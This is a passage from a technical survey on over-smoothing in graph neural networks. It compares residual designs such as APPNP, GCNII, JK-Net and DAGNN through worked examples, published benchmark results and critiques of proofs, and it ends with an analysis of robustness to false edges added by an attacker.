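| 5 | 0.008 | 0.290 | 1.200 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.286 | 1.200 |

The node values settle at 2.143 and 1.857 for the smaller residual weight, and at 2.6 and 1.4 for the larger. Convergence is fast in both cases because each step multiplies the distance to the limit by $(1-\alpha)/3$.

### The objective behind the update

The APPNP update is also a step of gradient descent, the standard method for minimising a function by moving repeatedly against its slope. The function here is

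$$J(Z)=\|Z-H\|^2+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,E(Z),$$

where $\|Z-H\|^2$ is the total squared distance from the input and $E(Z)$ is the Dirichlet energy, with its degree scaling. The first term penalises departures from the input, and the second penalises differences across edges. With the self-loops in $S$, the energy equals the trace of $Z^\top(I-S)Z$, so the gradient of $J$ is $2(Z-H)+2\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}(I-S)Z$. A step of size $\alpha/2$ against it gives

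$$Z-\alpha(Z-H)-(1-\alpha)(Z-SZ)=(1-\alpha)SZ+\alpha H,$$

which is APPNP's update. The function has a single minimum, the PageRank limit.

On the ring with $\alpha=0.5$, the energy and distance terms have equal weight. Leaving the input unchanged gives a total of 2.67, all from the energy term. Smoothing the values completely gives 4, all from the distance term. The lowest possible total is 1.6, reached with a gap of 1.2. At $\alpha=0.1$ the energy term has nine times the weight of the distance term, which is why the gap is so much smaller.

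Choosing a larger $\alpha$ in the objective means trusting the node features more relative to the edges. Neither term accounts for whether a particular node's features are correct, so corrupted features influence the result in the same way as correct ones. AirGNN, a model designed for corrupted features, changes the distance term for this reason.

### GCNII: an initial residual with learned weights

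APPNP's only learned weights are those of its MLP. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Deep Graph Convolutional Networks*, wanted a network that was deep in the ordinary sense, with learned weights and a nonlinearity at every layer. Each layer of their model, GCNII, computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Big(\big[(1-\alpha)SH^{(l)}+\alpha H^{(0)}\big]\big[(1-\beta_l)I+\beta_l W^{(l)}\big]\Big).$$

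The first bracket is APPNP's step. The second blends the learned weight matrix with the identity matrix, which on its own leaves features unchanged. Chen and colleagues call this identity mapping. The share of the learned matrix in layer $l$ is $\beta_l=\log(\gamma/l+1)$, where the user tunes $\gamma$. At $\gamma=1$, this share falls from 0.69 in the first layer to 0.016 in the 64th, so late layers hardly recombine the features. The starting representation $H^{(0)}$ can be the raw features or, when there are many of them, a shorter version computed by one ordinary neural-network layer.

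Chen and colleagues judged that an initial residual alone could not make a GCN deep. They regarded APPNP as a shallow model because it had no nonlinearities between propagation steps. By their reading of Klicpera and colleagues, APPNP avoided these because stacking them led to overfitting. Chen and colleagues' ablation, a test that adds or removes one component at a time, supported their judgement. Identity mapping alone barely slowed the decline in a GCN's accuracy with depth. The initial residual alone reduced the decline considerably, but two layers remained the best depth. Accuracy rose with added layers only when the model had both.

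They gave several reasons why identity mapping helps. When $\beta_l$ is small, a layer is nearly an APPNP step, so extra depth should do little damage. Recombining the feature columns less also helps when labels are few. The third reason uses Oono and Suzuki's bound, in which information is multiplied by at most $s\lambda$ per layer. Weight matrices close to the identity have singular values close to 1, which keeps $s$ from adding to the loss. But with $s$ at 1, the bound still shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ at every layer, so by this argument identity mapping can't stop over-smoothing by itself, which agrees with the ablation.

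Chen and colleagues also linked GCNII to LASSO, a method for recovering a signal from measurements when most of the signal's entries are zero. An iterative algorithm for LASSO repeats a step that resembles a GCNII layer. If the node's original features are the measurements, the initial residual corresponds to the term that ties the estimate to them.

In 2020 GCNII's accuracy at great depth was a striking result. The test used 20 labelled nodes per class, and the figures are test accuracy in per cent:

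| Dataset | Model | 2 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 81.1 | 69.5 | 64.9 | 28.7 |
| Cora | GCNII | 82.2 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 85.5 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 70.8 | 30.2 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Citeseer | GCNII | 68.2 | 70.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| Pubmed | GCN | 79.0 | 61.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Pubmed | GCNII | 78.2 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 79.7 |

The comparison with a collapsing GCN makes the model look better than it should, since nobody would use a 64-layer GCN. APPNP is a fairer baseline. It scored 83.3% on Cora, 71.8% on Citeseer and 80.1% on Pubmed in the same comparison, so the model's extra weights and layers gained about two points on Cora and Citeseer and almost nothing on Pubmed.

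Chen and colleagues proved that a GCNII with $K$ layers can produce any weighted sum of the mixtures $x, Sx,\dots,S^Kx$, whereas APPNP's weights follow the fixed schedule $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. The theorem shows that suitable network weights exist, but not that training will find them.

### Proofs without a nonlinearity

Scholkemper, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs*, studied a network that covers both APPNP and a simplified GCNII. It has learned weights but no nonlinearity:

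$$X^{(t+1)}=(1-\alpha)\,S\,X^{(t)}W_1^{(t)}+\alpha X^{(0)}W_2^{(t)} .$$

They drew the weights at random from a normal distribution, as in a network before training. They measured collapse as the squared distance from the representations to the nearest matrix whose columns are all multiples of a fixed vector $v$. For a suitable $v$, this distance is equivalent to Dirichlet energy up to constant factors. They proved that if the input has not already collapsed onto $v$, the distance stays above some positive constant at every depth with high probability.

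That result rules out complete collapse, but the representations could still lose most of their independent columns. Scholkemper and colleagues therefore also bounded how much each original feature column overlaps with the representations after any number of layers. Their printed formula cannot be right, because it makes a large overlap more probable than a small one. Only their qualitative claim that part of the signal survives is safe to use.

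Their most informative theorem shows that, by choosing its weights, such a network can reach exactly the outputs whose columns are combinations of the input columns and their propagated versions, $x, Sx, S^2x$ and so on. In the ring, the first two nodes have the same value in the input and, by symmetry, after every propagation step, so no choice of weights could separate them. The residual can only preserve distinctions that the input and the graph supply. Scholkemper and colleagues conclude that an initial residual does not help against over-smoothing if every node starts with the same features.

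Batch normalisation also prevents complete collapse, according to a parallel theorem. The representations converge to the leading eigenvectors of a slightly altered propagation matrix, so in the limit they depend on the graph and no longer on the input. An experiment with untrained 256-layer GCNs on Cora agreed with the theory for both methods, with and without ReLU. Scholkemper and colleagues compared kinds of normalisation in their accuracy tests on trained networks, so those tests don't show what the residual does after training.

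### Nonlinear networks and weights that differ by node

Shirzadi and colleagues extended the theory to networks with a nonlinearity and let every node have its own residual weight. Their inspiration was the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion dynamics, in which people adjust to their neighbours' opinions while holding on, more or less stubbornly, to the opinion they started with. Their paper gives each node a weight $\lambda_i$ on its neighbours' share. In terms of the residual weight $\alpha_i=1-\lambda_i$, the update is

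$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Big((I-\Lambda_\alpha)\,S\,H^{(l)}W^{(l)}+\Lambda_\alpha H^{(0)}\Theta^{(l)}\Big),$$

where $\Lambda_\alpha$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\alpha_i$, and $W^{(l)}$ and $\Theta^{(l)}$ are separate learned weights for the mixture and the input. Their version of $S$ has no self-loops. A small learned layer computes each $\alpha_i$ from the node's own features, so the model can also assign weights to nodes it has never seen.

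Their main theorem states that the Dirichlet energy stays above a positive floor at any depth. It needs several assumptions:

- The input has positive energy, and the residual weights stay away from both 0 and 1.
- The smallest non-zero singular values of the weight matrices stay above a fixed level, and the representations contain no component that multiplication by $S$ or by the weights would wipe out.
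- The nonlinearity never cuts the energy by more than a constant factor. Leaky ReLU, with its small slope $a$ for negative values, qualifies. Plain ReLU does not, because it turns a set of different negative values into identical zeros.
- The mixture and the restored input vary in the same direction across edges, on average, so that adding them cannot cancel their differences.

When all nodes share one residual weight, the proof is short. The last assumption makes the energy of the sum at least the energy of its two parts. If $w$ and $t$ denote the lower limits on the squared singular values of the two kinds of weight matrix, and $\sigma_S$ is the smallest non-zero singular value of $S$, then

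$$E(H^{(l+1)})\;\ge\;a^2(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_S^2\,w\,E(H^{(l)})+a^2\alpha^2\,t\,E(H^{(0)}).$$

The first term may shrink towards zero over many layers, but the second restores the same amount at every layer. That amount is a lower bound on the energy, and it can be very small. At a Leaky ReLU slope of 0.01, $\alpha=0.1$ and $t=1$, the second term guarantees only a millionth of the input's energy. A network could therefore satisfy the theorem and still have representations too similar to classify.

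The proof has a gap when residual weights differ between nodes. One step assumes that scaling each node by its own factor multiplies the energy by at least the square of the smallest factor, which is true when all nodes share a factor but can fail when the factors differ. One counterexample has two linked nodes with inputs 1 and 2, residual weights of $2/3$ and $1/3$, and learned weights of 1. After one layer, the first node has $\frac23\cdot1+\frac13\cdot2=\frac43$, and the second has $\frac13\cdot2+\frac23\cdot1=\frac43$. The energy is therefore zero, although the example meets every assumption of the theorem. It becomes positive again at the next layer, so the over-smoothing is not permanent, but the claimed lower bound does not hold at every layer. The theorem does hold for a single shared weight, and that result was already new for nonlinear networks.

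Shirzadi and colleagues motivate the assumption about direction by appealing to homophily, so their theorem is least well supported on heterophilic graphs, where their method does best. The evidence on those graphs is experimental and includes results for a simpler variant that learns no residual weights. This variant ranks the nodes by PageRank and gives one fixed neighbour share to the top 5%, 7% or 10% and a lower one to the rest. Under their equation, the top-ranked nodes keep 20–40% of their input at each layer and the others keep 70–90%. The idea came from small synthetic graphs, where they had observed that more central nodes tended to have higher $\lambda_i$.

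The table gives test accuracy in per cent on six heterophilic graphs. It compares the GCNII scores that Shirzadi and colleagues measured with those that Chen and colleagues published in 2020.

| Dataset | Homophily | GCN | GCNII, Shirzadi and colleagues | GCNII, Chen and colleagues | Learned node weights | PageRank weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.11 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 69.5 | 73.0 | 77.0 |
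| Wisconsin | 0.21 | 47.1 | 60.4 | 74.1 | 82.4 | 79.0 |
| Cornell | 0.30 | 40.3 | 47.0 | 74.9 | 67.8 | 72.4 |
| Chameleon | 0.23 | 33.4 | 36.2 | 60.6 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| Squirrel | 0.22 | 27.2 | 28.8 | – | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| Actor | 0.24 | 27.3 | 35.2 | – | 34.2 | 33.8 |

Shirzadi and colleagues report gains over GCNII of 17 to 29 points on the first five datasets. Compared with the GCNII scores that Chen and colleagues reported, the gains on Texas, Wisconsin and Chameleon shrink to between 4 and 8 points, and the new method scores lower on Cornell. The two studies split the data differently, so their scores are not strictly comparable. But their plain GCNs scored within four points of each other on Texas and Wisconsin, while their GCNIIs differed by 10 and 14, which suggests that the later GCNII baseline had poorer settings. The new models also do not lead on every dataset. DirGNN, which treats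 incoming and outgoing edges separately, scored 84.6% on Texas and 36.6% on Actor.

It is also unclear how much the node-specific weights contribute. The new models have separate learned weights for the input, and about 480,000 parameters on Cora compared with GCNII's 100,000. Chen and colleagues had already found that separate weights for the input raised GCNII's accuracy from 69.5% to 77.8% on Texas and from 74.1% to 81.6% on Wisconsin. The comparison lacks a version of the new model with one shared residual weight, which would isolate the effect of node-specific weights. It also lacks an MLP, which matters because a network in which most nodes keep 70–90% of their own input at every layer is already close to an MLP.

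The PageRank rule also fits poorly with an earlier finding by Chen and colleagues, who grouped nodes by degree. In deep GCNs with a previous-layer residual, accuracy fell fastest for nodes with many neighbours, and at 64 layers the network could no longer classify nodes with more than 100 neighbours. High-PageRank nodes usually have many neighbours, so the rule gives the least protection to the nodes that seem to need it most. This probably does little harm in networks of two to four layers, the range over which Shirzadi and colleagues tuned depth, where nodes with many neighbours also benefit most from averaging away noise.

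### Why preventing collapse may not raise accuracy

An initial residual restores a node's noise along with its signal. Wu and colleagues made this precise on their random graphs with two classes. With an initial residual, they found that the gap between the classes settles at

$$\frac{p+q}{p+\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}q}$$

of its original size, with $p$ and $q$ again the edge probabilities within and between classes. This is the multiplier derived above, with $\mu=(p-q)/(p+q)$. The noise has a floor too. Its variance cannot fall below a constant proportional to $\alpha^2$, however large the graph, because each node always keeps a share of its own noise.

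Adding the input features back preserves more of the gap between classes, but also more of the noise. For a rough calculation, take the earlier example of a node with 20 neighbours, nine in ten of them in its own class, and suppose that its neighbours have no other neighbours in common. Two steps of plain averaging cut the class gap to 64% and the spread of the noise to about 7%, so the gap becomes nine times larger relative to the noise. With $\alpha=0.1$, two steps leave slightly more of the gap, 69%, but about twice as much noise, 15%, so the gap becomes only 4.7 times larger relative to the noise.

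After 20 steps, a model with a residual separates the classes much better than plain averaging does, though both do worse than plain averaging after two steps. Plain averaging leaves about 1% of the gap between the classes after 20 steps. On a graph of 2,000 nodes, the spread of the noise cannot fall below about 2% of its initial value, so the classes are harder to tell apart than at the start. With the residual, 36% of the gap remains, and the improvement over the start stays near threefold.

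In Wu and colleagues' simulations with $\alpha=0.1$, APPNP lost less accuracy than plain averaging as they added steps, in all three kinds of graph. But on larger graphs and graphs with stronger communities, its best accuracy was lower than plain averaging's. They concluded that models based on PageRank still do best at shallow depth. On the ring, where even one step of plain averaging does harm, the residual does not make propagation worthwhile. With $\alpha=0.5$, in the limit of many steps, propagation keeps 60% of the gap but 69% of the noise.

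The conclusion about shallow depth is based on random graphs in which a few hops reach almost every node. Citation networks are sparser, and on them Klicpera and colleagues found that APPNP's accuracy rose until about ten steps, which they noted matched the greatest distance from any node to a labelled one. Depth can improve accuracy when labels are scarce and far away, as they also were in GCNII's 2020 results.

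In newer tests, little of that benefit remains. Kormann and colleagues retuned GCNII on seven datasets, and the 64-layer network never beat the two-layer one by more than 1.6 points. It was worse on the large citation network Ogbn-arxiv (56.2% against 58.2%) and on Photo, a network of products (85.1% against 86.9%). Their Pubmed accuracies are about eight points above those of 2020, so they probably trained on more labels, which would leave less room for added depth to improve accuracy. Shirzadi and colleagues' models also kept their accuracy as layers were added, but gained little.

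In Kormann and colleagues' tests, the best depth was clearest on Roman-empire, a strongly heterophilic graph of the words in one encyclopedia article. GCNII scored 56.9% with two layers, 65.1% with four and 58.0% with 64. The plain GCN scored 41.5% with two layers, 15 points below GCNII. Repeated mixing has barely begun at that depth, so most of GCNII's advantage there must come from direct access to each node's own features rather than from reducing over-smoothing.

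## Other ways of carrying earlier features forward

Other designs keep earlier features available without adding the input back at every step. Some carry forward the previous layer's output, some keep every layer's output until the end, some store a node's own features apart from its neighbours', and some learn how much of each to use. The ring of four nodes, where plain propagation cuts the class gap to a third at each step, shows how much of the input each design keeps.

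### Adding back the previous layer

A previous-layer residual, the usual kind in deep networks for images, mixes the new neighbourhood average with the representation from one step earlier:

$$Z^{(k+1)}=(1-\alpha)\,S\,Z^{(k)}+\alpha Z^{(k)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the previous state, not of the input. Each step multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue $\mu$ by $(1-\alpha)\mu+\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.5$, the class gap on the ring shrinks to two thirds of its size per step instead of one third. A gap of 2 falls to 0.263 after five steps, compared with 0.008 without the residual, and to 0.035 after ten. The residual slows the loss but doesn't stop it, because every factor except the one for eigenvalue 1 stays below 1 in size. In Cora, the slowest-decaying pattern would take about 380 steps to lose half its size, instead of 190.

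Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, describe the same behaviour in terms of influence, which is how much a change in one node's input features alters another node's final representation. Under a simplifying assumption about ReLU, they proved that influence in a GCN spreads like a random walk along the edges. In trained networks with a previous-layer residual, it spread roughly like a lazy random walk, which is more likely to stay at its current node at each step. The position of a lazy walk also eventually stops depending on where it started.

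Many networks add the two terms instead of averaging them. On the ring, $Z+SZ$ increases the class gap by a third at each step but doubles the value common to all nodes. Relative to the size of the representations, the gap therefore shrinks to two thirds of its previous value, so a fair measure of the lost separation has to account for size.

### Growth rates with random weights

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Connections Provably Mitigate Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, use such a measure to compare networks that have a weight matrix in every layer. Without and with the residual, their layers are

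$$H^{(t+1)}=P H^{(t)}W^{(t)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad H^{(t+1)}=H^{(t)}+\eta\,P H^{(t)}W^{(t)}.$$

The step size $\eta$, which they write as α, sets how much of the neighbourhood mixture each layer adds. Their measure divides the variation between nodes by the total squared size:

$$m(H)=\frac{\sum_i\|h_i-\bar h\|^2}{\sum_i\|h_i\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average representation. It is 0 when all nodes are identical.

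The theory assumes that the network has no activation function, that every layer uses the same averaging matrix $P$ on a connected graph, and that the weight matrices are drawn independently from one distribution. It therefore describes an untrained linear network. With a modified measure, the results also hold for matrices such as $S$, whose rows do not sum to 1.

The proof uses the multiplicative ergodic theorem, which describes long products of random matrices. Each matrix may stretch or shrink a vector unpredictably, but with probability one, the product grows or shrinks at a fixed exponential rate in the long run. Each eigenvector pattern of $P$ evolves separately, so the problem reduces to comparing the patterns' growth rates.

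Without a residual, a layer multiplies the pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $\lambda$ and by $W^{(t)}$. All patterns pass through the same weights, so the weights cancel in $m$, which compares one pattern with another. In the long run, the square root of $m$ shrinks per layer by a factor of exactly the largest $|\lambda|$ below 1, whatever the distribution of the weights. On the ring this factor is $1/3$. Oono and Suzuki's earlier theorem gave only an upper bound, which depended on the weights.

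With a residual, the pattern passes through $I+\eta\lambda W^{(t)}$ instead, so the weights affect different patterns differently. If $R(\eta\lambda)$ is the growth rate of that product, the square root of $m$ changes per layer by

$$\frac{\max_{\lambda\neq 1}R(\eta\lambda)}{\max_{\lambda}R(\eta\lambda)}.$$

This is exact for the GCN's averaging matrix and a lower bound in general. Setting every weight matrix to the identity and $\eta=1$ gives $(4/3)/2 = 2/3$ on the ring, as found above.

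Chen, Lin and colleagues proved that the residual slows the decay at every step size when the weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Take 32 features per node, a weight variance of $1/32$ and $\eta=0.1$. Expanding their formula for small $\eta$ then shows that the class difference on the ring loses about 0.4% of its relative size per layer and takes roughly 170 layers to halve. Much of that slowness comes from the small step, which adds little of the neighbourhood mixture at each layer.

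For some other distributions the ratio is exactly 1, so $m$ cannot decay exponentially. It could still approach zero more slowly, so even this result does not give a positive lower bound on the differences between nodes. The favourable cases depend on negative weights, which make a layer subtract the neighbours' average. On the ring, with a weight of −1 and $\eta=0.5$, the common value halves at each step while the class gap falls only to five sixths of its previous value, so the classes stand out more.

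Chen, Lin and colleagues passed Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed through untrained networks of 1,000 layers with $\eta=0.1$. The measure $m$ fell faster without the residual in every setting, including those with ReLU and Leaky ReLU, which the theory does not cover. They then trained networks of up to 300 layers. As depth grew, training loss and test accuracy generally improved for residual networks and worsened for plain GCNs. They did not compare these networks with ones using an initial residual. The results also don't show whether the residual helped by preserving features better or by making training easier. Park and colleagues considered training difficulty the main problem in deep GCNs.

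### Paths through the network

Another way to compare the two kinds of residual is to expand them into paths. In *Universal Deep GNNs*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) omit the activation function and treat each layer of a residual network as a choice between propagating and skipping. A ten-layer network with a previous-layer residual then has 1,024 paths from input to output. One skips every layer and delivers the input unchanged, while 252 propagate five times. These medium-length paths dominate the output, and the features they carry become smoother as layers are added.

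An initial residual gives only 11 paths in a ten-layer network, one for each number of propagation steps from zero to ten. Each skips some early layers and then propagates through the rest. These paths are a subset of those in the ordinary residual network. Chen, Liu and colleagues infer that the ordinary residual may be more expressive, and look to training to explain why it fails in deep GNNs.

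The subset relation is correct, but it does not follow that the larger network can produce every output of the smaller one, because paths share weights. In a two-layer network with a single feature column and weights $a$ and $b$, the outputs are

$$\text{initial: } H+b\,SH+ab\,S^2H,\qquad \text{previous-layer: } H+(a+b)\,SH+ab\,S^2H.$$

With $a=b=1$, the initial residual produces $H+SH+S^2H$. To match this with one feature column, the previous-layer residual would need two real weights whose sum and product are both 1, and no such numbers exist. With two feature columns, it can match the output using weight matrices that rotate by 60 degrees in opposite directions. Counting paths therefore does not show which design can express more. A design that can keep the input may also still lose it in training.

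Chen, Liu and colleagues also find a weakness in the initial residual when they analyze training. It gives the input a short route forward, but the error signal for an early weight matrix still has to travel back through every later propagation step, as in a plain GCN. Early layers are therefore hard to train even when the output remains accurate. The model they propose uses a previous-layer residual and multiplies each layer's propagated term by a learned coefficient that starts at zero, so the network begins by copying its input and learns during training how much propagation to add.

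### Combining all layers at the end

Xu and colleagues were concerned that one depth cannot suit every node. A few steps from a node in a graph's dense core reach almost everything, while the same number from a node on a sparse branch reach very little. Their jumping knowledge network (JK-Net) sends every layer's output straight to the end, where it combines them in one of three ways:

- Concatenation places the layers' outputs side by side, and a shared weight matrix then mixes them.
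- Max-pooling takes the largest value across layers, separately for each feature.
- Attention computes a weight for each layer, separately for each node, and takes a weighted average.

How much of the input survives depends on whether the list of layers includes layer 0. The general formula starts at layer 1, where the class gap on the ring has already shrunk by two thirds. In their citation experiments, Xu and colleagues also included the linearly transformed features from before any propagation.

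A six-layer JK-Net with max-pooling reached 89.6% accuracy on Cora, against 88.2% for the best GCN, which had two layers. On Citeseer, the best JK-Net had only one layer. These are averages over three random splits with 60% of nodes used for training, so the gains are modest evidence. The influence maps are more informative. They show that at nodes attached to a well-connected hub, the trained JK-Net gave most influence to the node itself, which a GCN of the same depth could not do.

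Liu, Gao and Ji (2020), in *Towards Deeper Graph Neural Networks*, apply a similar idea to a decoupled model. Their DAGNN transforms the features with an MLP, propagates the result $K$ times and adds up all the versions, including the unpropagated one:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\mathrm{diag}(s_k)\,S^k f_\theta(X)\Big),\qquad s_k=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(S^k f_\theta(X)\,w\big).$$

The vector $w$ has one learned number per class. It gives every node a score between 0 and 1 for each hop, and a node's scores need not sum to 1.

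If all scores were equal and summed to 1, hops 0 to 10 on the ring would keep

$$\tfrac{1}{11}\big(1+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac{1}{3^{10}}\big)=0.136$$

of the class gap, close to the 0.143 that an initial residual keeps at $\alpha=0.1$. The resemblance ends as depth grows. Equal weights over 100 hops keep only 0.015, because the input is then one term among 101.

DAGNN's lead was largest when labels were scarce. With one labelled paper per class on Cora, its accuracy was 58.4%, against 44.7% for APPNP and 34.7% for the GCN. With 100 per class, the accuracies were 87.1%, 85.4% and 84.7%. Protection from over-smoothing is unlikely to explain much of this lead at ten hops, because Liu and colleagues found that plain decoupled propagation, which does not add earlier features back, began to lose accuracy on Cora only at about 75 hops. They attribute the lead to DAGNN's node-specific scores.

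### Keeping a node's own features separate

Concatenation can also happen inside each layer. GraphSAGE, a GNN designed to handle nodes it has not seen in training, computes

$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Big(W^{(l)}\big[\,h_v^{(l)}\,\|\,\mathrm{average}_{u\sim v}\,h_u^{(l)}\big]\Big),$$

where $\|$ places two lists side by side and $u\sim v$ means that $u$ is a neighbour of $v$. Other averages can replace the mean. On the ring, a node in the first class has the pair (3, 2) and a node in the second has (1, 2). The neighbours' average contains no information about the class, but the node's own value keeps the whole gap of 2. A GCN layer would have blended the two numbers and cut the gap to 0.667.

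This separation lasts only one layer, because the weight matrix then combines the two halves. The operation is therefore equivalent to a previous-layer residual with separate learned weights for the node and its neighbours. The node's features can last through many layers if the weights on its own half are larger, but if the weights on both halves are equal, the ring's class gap halves at each layer.

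H2GCN, a model designed for heterophilic graphs, keeps this separation throughout. In each round it averages separately over a node's direct neighbours and over the nodes exactly two hops away, excluding the node itself from both, and concatenates the two averages. At the end it concatenates the outputs of all rounds with the initial transformed features. After one round on the ring, a node in the first class has (3, 2, 1) and one in the second has (1, 2, 3). The nodes two hops away belong to the opposite class, which would harm a model that averaged everything together but gives H2GCN a second usable signal. The drawback is that each round doubles the length of the representation.

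### Learning the weights

*On the Equivalence of Decoupled Graph Convolution Network and Label Propagation* (2020) writes decoupled models as $\sum_k\beta_kS^kf_\theta(X)$, differing only in the hop weights $\beta_k$. APPNP fixes these weights in advance, while GPR-GNN (from "generalised PageRank") learns one per hop together with the MLP and allows negative values. With weights of 1 on the input and −1 on the first hop, the ring's values become (0.667, 0.667, −0.667, −0.667), which removes the common value and keeps two thirds of the class gap. Training can still set the input's weight to zero.

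DAGNN's scores vary from node to node, unlike GPR-GNN's hop weights, which are the same for all nodes. *Interpreting and Unifying Graph Neural Networks with An Optimization Framework* (2021) derives DAGNN from an optimisation objective, but it gives all nodes the same score at each hop and approximates the scores with a single parameter, which removes the variation between nodes that distinguishes DAGNN.

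*DRGCN* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the initial residual and learns its weight for each node and layer. A small network compares a node's current representation with its initial one, and a recurrent network with memory across layers turns the comparison into a residual weight. The learned weights were small in early layers, then rose and levelled off, so the model restored more of the input as propagation diluted it. On Cora with 64 layers, a tuned GCNII scored 87.1%. Weights that depended only on the node and its current representation gave 86.9%, and adding the memory across layers gave 87.5%. Shirzadi and colleagues did not establish how much node-specific weights contribute, and these results suggest they add little on a homophilous graph.

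Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Graph Neural Networks via Posteriori-Sampling-based Node-Adaptive Residual Module*, draw each node's coefficient at random, at prediction time as well as in training. A small GNN computes the mean and spread of the distribution, so that the method carries over to nodes without labels. Their update is

$$H^{(k)}=H^{(1)}+C\,\big(H^{(1)}-\mathrm{GraphConv}(H^{(k-1)})\big),$$

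where the diagonal matrix $C$ holds coefficients between 0 and 1. It anchors every layer to the first layer's output, which has already passed through one round of mixing. It also subtracts the propagated term. In a linear version on the ring with all coefficients at 0.5, the class gap settles at 0.857, larger than the 0.667 in the first layer's output.

Zhou and colleagues argue that random coefficients make products of propagation matrices smooth more slowly, but their proof uses a theorem about matrices whose rows sum to 1, and the rows of their matrices do not. If every coefficient is one half, for example, the product is $S^k/2^k$, whose rows become proportional as fast as those of $S^k$. The experimental support is better, since the module beat a plain GCN on all six datasets in their main comparison, with gains of 2.5 points on Cora and 7.5 on Squirrel, another network of Wikipedia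 pages.

*Personalized Layer Selection for Graph Neural Networks* (Sharma, Rakesh and colleagues, 2025) presents MetSelect, which chooses one layer for each node instead of blending layers. At every layer from 0 to $L$, it averages the representations of each class's training nodes to get a prototype for that class. It then measures each node's distance to the prototypes, scaled by the spread of representations at that layer, and classifies the node from the layer where the scaled distance to the nearest prototype is smallest. (The printed selection formula has the opposite sign from this description.) A node assigned to layer 0 is classified from its own features alone.

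In two-layer networks, most nodes in Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed used layer 2, while nodes in Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin used layer 0 most often. Adding MetSelect raised a GCN's score from 61.6% to 76.5% on Wisconsin and from 58.7% to 68.9% on Cornell, but lowered it from 67.0% to 64.1% on Texas and slightly on Cora. The benefit is clearest in deep networks. On Ogbn-arxiv with 32 layers, the GCN scored 6% without MetSelect and 62% with it.

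*Residual Network and Embedding Usage* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines designs by adding 0.2 times the input and 0.7 times the previous layer at each step, then learning a weighted sum over layers. Its eight-layer model scored 72.6% on Ogbn-arxiv, above the GCN's 71.7% and about the same as the 72.7% the paper lists for GCNII.

### Built-in and learned floors

With fixed weights, the designs differ most at large depth. The table gives the share of the ring's class gap that remains.

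| Design | 10 steps | 100 steps | Floor under the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain propagation | 0.00002 | 0 | None |
| Previous-layer residual, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.017 | 0 | None |
| Equal average of all hops | 0.136 | 0.015 | Falls as hops are added |
| Initial residual, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.143 | 0.143 | Built in |
| Concatenation that includes layer 0 | 1 | 1 | Built in, if the classifier uses it |

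GraphSAGE, GPR-GNN, DAGNN and MetSelect can all preserve the input, but only if training finds suitable weights or scores. DRGCN offers a stronger guarantee because its residual weight is always above zero, although that weight has no fixed minimum.

DRGCN needs many labels to learn how much of the input features to keep. It slightly outperformed GCNII on Cora when trained on 1,000 labelled papers, but with the standard 140 it scored 58.0%, about the same as an MLP, while GCNII scored 85.3%. Zhang and colleagues chose the training-set size for their depth experiments after seeing these results, so the setting favours their model. Training on several randomly altered copies of the data raised DRGCN's score with 140 labels to 85.8%.

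The initial residual guarantees every layer a share of the input features, which can be a disadvantage when those features are poor. Zhou and colleagues deleted the features of all validation and test nodes and picked the best depth for each model. With a GCN, the previous-layer residual beat the initial residual by 76.8% to 65.1% on Cora, 60.4% to 50.7% on Citeseer and 76.6% to 70.4% on Pubmed. This is probably because the initial residual keeps adding back empty features, whereas the previous-layer residual carries forward what the node has gathered from its neighbours. With a GAT, the two designs scored within a point of each other on all three datasets, so the disadvantage also depends on how the network weighs each node's neighbours.

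## Changed edges: when the untouched input helps

The initial residual is a disadvantage when features are missing but an advantage when edges are changed. A structural attack leaves every node's own features intact, so the attacker cannot alter what the model takes directly from them.

### One node and its false neighbours

Suppose a node has a single feature with value +1 and two neighbours with the same value, and a positive score puts it in the correct class. An attacker then attaches $m$ false neighbours, each with value −1. A model that averages over the node and all its neighbours gives the score

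$$\frac{3-m}{3+m},$$

which is zero with three false neighbours and negative with four. A model that puts a weight of 0.6 on the node's own feature and 0.4 on the average of its neighbours gives

$$0.6+0.4\cdot\frac{2-m}{2+m}.$$

The fraction cannot go below −1, so the score never falls below 0.2.

| False neighbours | Plain average | Weight 0.6 on own feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
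| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −0.14 | 0.47 |
| 10 | −0.54 | 0.33 |
| 100 | −0.94 | 0.22 |

In the plain average, the node's own share is $1/(3+m)$, so it shrinks with each false neighbour. In the second model, the share stays at 0.6 however many edges the attacker adds.

The number of false neighbours needed to flip a prediction depends strongly on the weight $w$ on the node's own feature. With $d$ true neighbours, the score reaches zero at $m=d/(1-2w)$ false ones. For two true neighbours, that is 2.5 false ones at $w=0.1$ and ten at $w=0.4$. At $w=0.5$ or above, no number of false neighbours is enough. APPNP usually uses a residual weight of 0.1, far below that level. One APPNP step, which also has a self-loop, gives a score of −0.03 with four false neighbours, so the prediction flips at the same point as under plain averaging.

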